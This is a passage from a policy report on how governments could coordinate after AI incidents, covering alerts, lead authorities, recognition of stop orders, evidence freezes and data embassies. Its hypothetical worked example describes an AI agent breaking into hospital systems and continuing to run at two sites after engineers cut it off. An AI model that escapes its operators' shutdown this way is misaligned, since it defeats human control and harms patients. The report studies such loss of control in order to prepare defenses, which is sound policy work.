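Wilkinson and colleagues compare past crises and find that cooperation is more likely when the harm affects all major powers equally and nobody disputes the cause. The 2008 financial crisis produced new international rules, while during COVID-19 governments argued about the origin of the disease and competed for vaccines. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 met neither condition, because foreign users lost access through a decision made in Washington and the company disputed the danger. An incident may therefore not lead governments to cooperate, which is a reason to agree on procedures beforehand.

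### When to alert other governments

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state responsible must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. Each party must also name a contact point reachable at any hour.

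The convention is weak because each state judges its own accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no country has accepted responsibility.

The International Health Regulations leave governments less discretion. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if it judges that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread to other countries, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A single case of smallpox or SARS always requires notification. The WHO can also follow up reports from other sources. It first learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan in December 2019 from a notice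 on a local health authority's website.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew on these and other precedents to design a test for AI incidents. They started with 27 possible considerations and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order. The test has three possible results: escalate the incident for international coordination, alert other countries, or take no international action. The table applies the criteria to the invented hospital break-ins in the worked example.

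| Criterion | Question | Hospital break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Is it excluded, for example as a military matter? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control? | Arguable; the agent kept running at two sites after engineers cut it off at the first |
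| 4. Pattern | Does it share a cause with other incidents? | Yes; assess the three break-ins together |
| 5. Severity | Is the harm severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 of 5)? | Probably not |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require other countries? | Partly; two of the three sites were abroad |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Only if the copied patient files leak |
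| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a weakness that threatens others? | Yes; another customer's agent could do the same |

The incident would therefore qualify for at least an alert. Whether to escalate it depends on what counts as losing control, and three governments could easily disagree about that at hour 2.

The third criterion is the most useful addition to existing law. It lets a government raise the alarm before anyone is hurt, just as a single case of smallpox is enough to do so under the health regulations. A developer that detects the theft of its weights usually cannot see what the thief does with them, so a rule that requires proof of harm may take effect too late.

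Gomez and colleagues tested the criteria on ten real incidents, using only what an assessor could have known at each step. Five qualified for escalation and two for an alert, while three required no international action. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. They worked less well on harm that builds up gradually. In one incident, users of the Grok chatbot generated about 6,700 sexualized images an hour at the peak without the subjects' consent. In another, OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Neither incident scored above level 3 in any category of harm, because the severity scale has no good measure of distress or lost dignity. Both were still escalated because their combined harm was considered severe,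 so the assessors' judgment seems to have mattered more in these cases than the written thresholds.

The three discarded incidents show other gaps. The first was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Investigators often cannot confirm this in the first hours, so a government using the test should treat the first criterion as provisional. The second was military, and the third concerned OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting. OpenAI held important information, but its system had not caused the attack.

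Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria would raise a false alarm, and the same team designed the test, chose the incidents and judged the results. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend replacing legal tests that nobody can apply under time pressure with measurable ones. EU rules for banks, for example, use thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or two or more affected member states.

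Close allies could adopt such criteria through a memorandum, but a government can pass on only what it knows, so alerts between states depend on domestic rules that require companies to report incidents. Even if the US government had been required to alert Australia, the Medicare portal breach would not have come to light any sooner unless OpenAI had told the US government.

Reporting an incident may also hurt the government that reports it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. Similarly, an American alert about an American model could prompt a dozen foreign stop orders. Governments could reduce this risk by keeping the first alert confidential and promising to consult the sender before restricting the model. The promise would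 be hard to enforce, because the International Health Regulations already require states to justify extra travel restrictions and many states imposed them on South Africa anyway. But concealing an incident is also risky, because victims abroad may discover it first and then trust the state less.

### Who leads the response

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an airliner crashes investigates the accident, so governments do not have to negotiate over who will do it. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the country where its operator is based, can each send an accredited representative, who may examine the wreckage, see the evidence and comment on the draft report. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, and any criminal inquiry is separate.

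The leading country can delegate the work. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands, the home of most of the victims. Participants can also disagree in public. Ethiopia led the inquiry into the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, and American investigators published their own comments on its final report because they thought it neglected the crew's performance.

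The worst failure followed the shooting down of a Ukrainian airliner by Iranian forces near Tehran in January 2020. Iran had the right to lead the inquiry into an act of its own military. The flight recorders took about six months to reach France for reading, and Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, rejected the final report as inadequate.

An AI incident can happen in several countries at once, so its location does not determine which country should lead the response. It may help to choose the lead separately for stopping the damage and for finding its cause. The operator's home state is usually best placed to lead the effort to stop the damage, because it can reach the staff and control software most quickly. The country that suffers the most serious harm has a better claim to lead the investigation. If several countries suffer similar harm, as in the worked example, the first to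 send an alert could lead the investigation until the others agree on a different country. The remaining countries would have accredited representatives with access to the logs.

The EU's experience under the GDPR shows that a rule giving one authority the lead needs an exception for emergencies. The authority where a company has its main European office normally leads cross-border cases. For many American companies this is the Irish authority, which other countries have complained is slow. In urgent cases, another authority can act alone within its own territory for up to three months. Hamburg's regulator used this power in May 2021 to stop Facebook from using data from German WhatsApp users. Two months later, the board of European regulators declined to make the ban permanent. Such an exception makes contradictory orders possible again, but only within one territory and for a limited time.

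Countries could choose a lead authority and arrange joint calls with only a memorandum, but they would need legislation to give foreign representatives access to customers' logs or to prevent a second regulator from acting. Partners will worry that a home state in the lead would protect its own company, as Iran protected its military. They could keep the right to publish a dissent and to issue their own orders at home after 72 hours. These rights would not force an unwilling lead authority to share evidence, so the arrangement suits countries that already trust one another.

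### Recognizing a foreign stop order for a few days

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it had about 900,000 derivatives contracts, which are agreements whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Many of the other parties had the right to cancel immediately, and their cancellations deepened the losses. Regulators now want cancellations paused for a day or two when a bank is failing, to allow time to move its contracts to a healthy owner. A country can impose the pause by statute, but a foreign court might not apply that statute to a contract governed by the law of the court's own country.

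The banks dealt with this problem by contract. In November 2014, 18 large banks agreed to respect the pauses imposed by one another's home laws, using a standard text from their trade association. Regulators in several countries later required banks to put similar terms in their contracts. Under the main American rule, the pause ends at 5 p.m. on the business day after the government takes over the bank.

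No crisis has fully tested the arrangement. Credit Suisse, one of the 18, collapsed in March 2023, but Switzerland arranged for UBS to take it over instead of using the resolution plan it had prepared. The banks' agreement shows that companies and regulators can settle such terms beforehand, but not yet that the terms work in a crisis.

Countries could agree in advance to treat each other's stop orders as a valid reason for an operator to suspend a service for 72 hours. No participating country would penalize the operator for the interruption. Local police would not have to enforce the foreign order, which makes the commitment easier to accept. In return, the country issuing the order would have to give its reasons and a contact in writing, set an end date, and let listed essential services continue until a replacement was ready, unless those services were themselves the danger. After 72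 hours, each country would decide for itself.

The June order helps show how long recognition should last. It arrived late on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic's staff did not meet Commerce officials until Monday. A 48-hour period would have ended before that meeting. A 72-hour period would have ended late on Monday afternoon, which might have given other governments time to learn the result. The banks' rule avoids this problem by counting business days, but hospitals also need their systems at weekends.

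Governments could agree not to impose penalties, but contracts with customers would need matching terms, as the banks' contracts did. For example, an operator could promise a hospital a tested substitute, and the hospital could agree not to treat a suspension of up to 72 hours as a breach. EU law on failing banks lets authorities refuse to recognize a foreign measure that would endanger domestic financial stability. An AI agreement could include a similar exception for measures that would endanger life.

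The June order showed that Washington can already switch off other countries' AI services without their consent. Governments without large AI companies may still object to giving that consent in an agreement, though the agreement would at least attach conditions. It is harder to see why the United States would accept conditions on a power it already has. It would gain protection against a host country's order to keep a dangerous model running, and similar treatment for its own stop orders against foreign models, but those benefits may not persuade an administration that refused even Britain an exemption in June.

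### Freezing evidence first and protecting the operator

Authorities can secure evidence immediately and decide later who may read it. EU competition officials do this when a company claims that a document contains confidential legal advice. During an inspection at Akzo Nobel's premises in Manchester in February 2003, officials sealed some of the disputed papers in an envelope so that a court could decide whether they were entitled to read them. The EU's highest court settled the last part of the dispute more than seven years later, in September 2010, and the papers survived the delay.

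Governments could agree that, in an AI incident, any participating country may ask for relevant logs, model versions and machine memory to be frozen for 90 days in the country where they are held. The operator would make a sealed copy and give investigators its hash, while engineers used another copy to repair the fault. The freeze alone would not give anyone abroad access, though investigators could still ask for analysis where the data is held. Existing networks for preserving evidence of crimes could carry the requests, but governments would have to extend them to incidents with no suspected crime.

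An operator that freezes evidence can break a law that requires deletion, so it needs legal protection. Existing protections mostly cover orders from the jurisdiction that grants the protection. The American Stored Communications Act gives a provider a defense if it relies in good faith on a court order. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation shields providers from liability to users for obeying a European order in good faith, but doesn't release them from their data protection duties. Neither clearly protects a company that breaks one country's rule to obey another country's urgent order.

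Countries could agree in advance to protect operators that follow another country's provisional order, as long as the operator can reverse the step it takes. For example, if country A ordered an operator to keep a file or disconnect a machine, country B would not punish the operator for complying. To qualify, the operator would have to tell both authorities within six hours, choose the least intrusive step that satisfied the order, and undo it if a competent court in B ordered it to. The protection would not cover harm that the AI system had already caused. It also would not cover handing over data, because nobody can reverse a disclosure.

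The protection should also cover withholding data while an official request is pending. Under such a rule, Canada could have sent France a treaty request for OVHcloud's data and postponed any penalty until France had answered, which might have made the prosecution unnecessary.

A regulator can promise in a letter not to fine a company, but the letter would not normally bind prosecutors or stop customers from suing. Full protection would need a statute in each country, which could take years. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a closed discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, records the view that a punitive system discourages companies from disclosing incidents. It recommends protection from competition law for companies that share safety information with one another, although not every participant endorsed every proposal.

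The most serious risk is that an operator could encourage a friendly government to order the logs sealed, then claim the protection by saying it obeyed in good faith. A court in any affected country should therefore be able to examine how the order came about, and the operator should lose its protection if it sought the order to hide evidence. To protect privacy, each request to freeze logs should name a system and a period of hours or days. A freeze as wide as the New York order against OpenAI would keep millions of unrelated conversations.

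### Choosing one country's law for a data center

More ambitiously, countries could agree in advance whose law governs the data in a building. Estonia and Luxembourg did this in a 2017 treaty that created the first data embassy. Estonia keeps copies of essential state records there, such as its land and population registers, so that its government could keep working after an invasion or a cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, or search or seize the equipment. The two countries wrote a special treaty because existing conventions on diplomatic premises did not clearly cover a data center. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

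Gulf states have proposed extending the idea to private companies. A law Bahrain adopted in 2018 allows data that foreign customers keep in its cloud data centers to remain subject to their home country's law. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law with three kinds of site. At the first, a foreign government would run its own systems under its own law, much as Estonia does in Luxembourg. At the second, companies would operate under the law of a foreign country that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. At the third, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' data under the law of an approved foreign country. France and the United Arab Emirates also included "virtual data embassies" in an AI agreement in February 2025.

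There is little evidence of how these arrangements would work in an AI incident. Estonia's site holds one government's records and serves no outside customers, whereas an AI service can harm people in the host country or anywhere else. Estonia has also not had to run its government from the site. A data embassy removes only the host's territorial claim to jurisdiction, so the operator's home state and any country where harm occurs can still assert their own claims. Legal immunity also does not protect a site from missiles or drones, a risk shown by the strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

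A host country will be reluctant to give up the power to stop a dangerous machine on its territory. Consular law contains a possible model for a compromise. Local officials normally need permission to enter the working areas of a consulate, but they may assume they have it in a fire or other disaster that requires prompt protective action. A data embassy agreement could similarly let the host disconnect a site from the network in an emergency without reading or copying anything on it. The home country would then have a short time to challenge the disconnection.

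Data embassies are best suited to protecting stored records or a backup copy of a model for public services. They are much less suitable for a busy commercial site with users in many countries.

### What operators can prepare alone

Operators can make some conflicts less likely without waiting for a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend adding "kill switches", which stop or pause a system, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it starts to produce certain dangerous outputs. To cope with conflicting orders, an operator would need a separate kill switch for each region and one for all regions. The operator should also be able to disable a model without cutting the machine's power.

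A business customer could agree by contract, before any incident, that the operator may give the logs of the customer's agent to the authorities of a country where the agent has broken into a system. The customer's consent lifts the American ban on disclosing contents. The agreement should be prominent and specific, because a court may doubt that a customer consented through a vague sentence in long terms of service. A criminal might refuse to sign, but the operator could make consent a condition of using agents with internet access.

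An operator can also store names separately from an agent's commands, keep a tested replacement model ready, give staff in each country written authority to act at night, and ask its lawyers for opinions on the laws most likely to conflict.

Preparations like these deteriorate without practice. The Future Society reports that many organizations have never tested their response plans, and that new AI capabilities can make procedures obsolete. A useful drill would give staff two contradictory orders and measure how long they take to shut down one region, move its essential users and preserve its logs. Regulators could ask for the results instead of relying on the operator's word.

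One commercial argument against regional switches is that governments may issue more orders once they know an operator can obey them. Without the switches, however, the operator may have to shut down everywhere. The switches also create a security risk, since an attacker who gained control of one could cut off hospitals. Requiring two employees to approve each use would reduce that risk but add a delay of a few minutes.

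### What allies and rivals might accept

The United States and China have already agreed on the most basic procedure, a channel for AI incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), both governments announced the channel and further talks on AI after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, and China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on military crisis communications. Neither government's text defines an incident, and the two use different terms. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

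US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the US and China expected to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff their alert channel or what would follow an alert. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first AI talks took place within the two countries' trade consultations. Trade officials can arrange a channel, but people who understand AI systems will have to staff it, including at night.

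Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump said afterwards that they favored "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). An operator that received conflicting orders from two countries could not use that principle to decide which one to obey.

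Cold War history gives some reason to take a narrow agreement seriously. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Neither had to let the other inspect the weapon. But a communication channel also needs someone willing to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

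Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a deeper agreement is unlikely because the United States sees little reason to restrict its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China will not accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights. Rival countries are therefore more likely to warn each other than to share evidence.

| Procedure | Close allies | United States and China |
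|---|---|---|
| Alerts | Possible within months through a memorandum | Agreed in principle; definitions and staffing unclear |
| Lead authority | Possible for stopping the damage; access to logs needs legislation | Unlikely; each would lead at home |
| 72-hour recognition of stop orders | Possible, with an exception for essential services | Very unlikely |
| Freezing evidence in place | Possible soon for crimes; wider use needs new powers | Possible if each keeps the evidence at home |
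| Protection for the operator | Needs legislation in each country | Unlikely |
| One country's law for a site | Possible for particular sites | Very unlikely |

Allies that already share intelligence or test models together could agree on procedures first. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the international network of AI safety institutes host rapid-response teams of technical experts. The institutes could identify a fault and advise on a repair, but most cannot order a company to do anything. Participants in The Future Society's discussion noted that enforcement powers could damage the voluntary relationships that give institutes early access to models. A team would therefore need an official from a regulator on each call.

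Most of those participants wanted common international practices, while others doubted that countries with different attitudes to risk could agree on them. The summary recommends systems that can work together without identical laws. Alerts and evidence freezes fit this advice because each country can carry them out under its own law. Countries need more trust to temporarily recognize each other's stop orders.

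That trust is now scarce even among allies. Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and the EU could sign an agreement without the United States. It would help them share warnings and preserve evidence, but it would do little about stop orders because it would not bind the United States, which has the most powerful operators. India, which is neither a close ally nor a rival of the United States, would also have to join before any of these procedures could help with the Indian orders in the worked example.

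### The four collisions in the worked example

| Collision | Most useful procedure | Would it remove the conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| American secrecy and India's six-hour report | A confidential alert between governments that counts as the operator's report | Yes, if Indian rules accept it |
| American stop order and dose checks in Dublin | An exception for essential services, or a tested substitute model | Yes |
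| American stop order and India's demand to keep a machine running | Freezing evidence in place, with protection for the operator | Yes for the power supply; not for access to the memory |
| American warrant and patient files in Ireland | Freezing evidence, with no penalty while a treaty request is pending | It would postpone the conflict |

In the first collision, the FBI could ask the American contact point to warn CERT-In directly. This would matter most if a court had forbidden the operator to reveal the intrusion. CERT-In would have to change its rules so that the official warning satisfied the operator's duty, and it would probably insist on the details within a few days.

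Either an exception in the American order or a substitute model prepared beforehand would have covered the four-hour gap at the Dublin hospital. Preparing a substitute faces the fewest obstacles of all the procedures because it needs no agreement between governments. It would also help if the main model failed for an ordinary technical reason.

Under a freeze, the operator could leave the Mumbai machine on but disconnected, and both governments would promise not to punish the operator for doing so. The freeze would not settle how much of the machine's memory Indian examiners may copy. Even if the examiners were accredited representatives, they would need an American license for any part that contained model weights.

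For the Irish patient files, protecting the operator from contempt fines would give it and the FBI time to request the files under the treaty. If Ireland refused and the American judge still wanted the files, the operator would face the same conflict again. Resolving that conflict would require an agreement on access to evidence, such as the one the EU and the United States have stopped negotiating.
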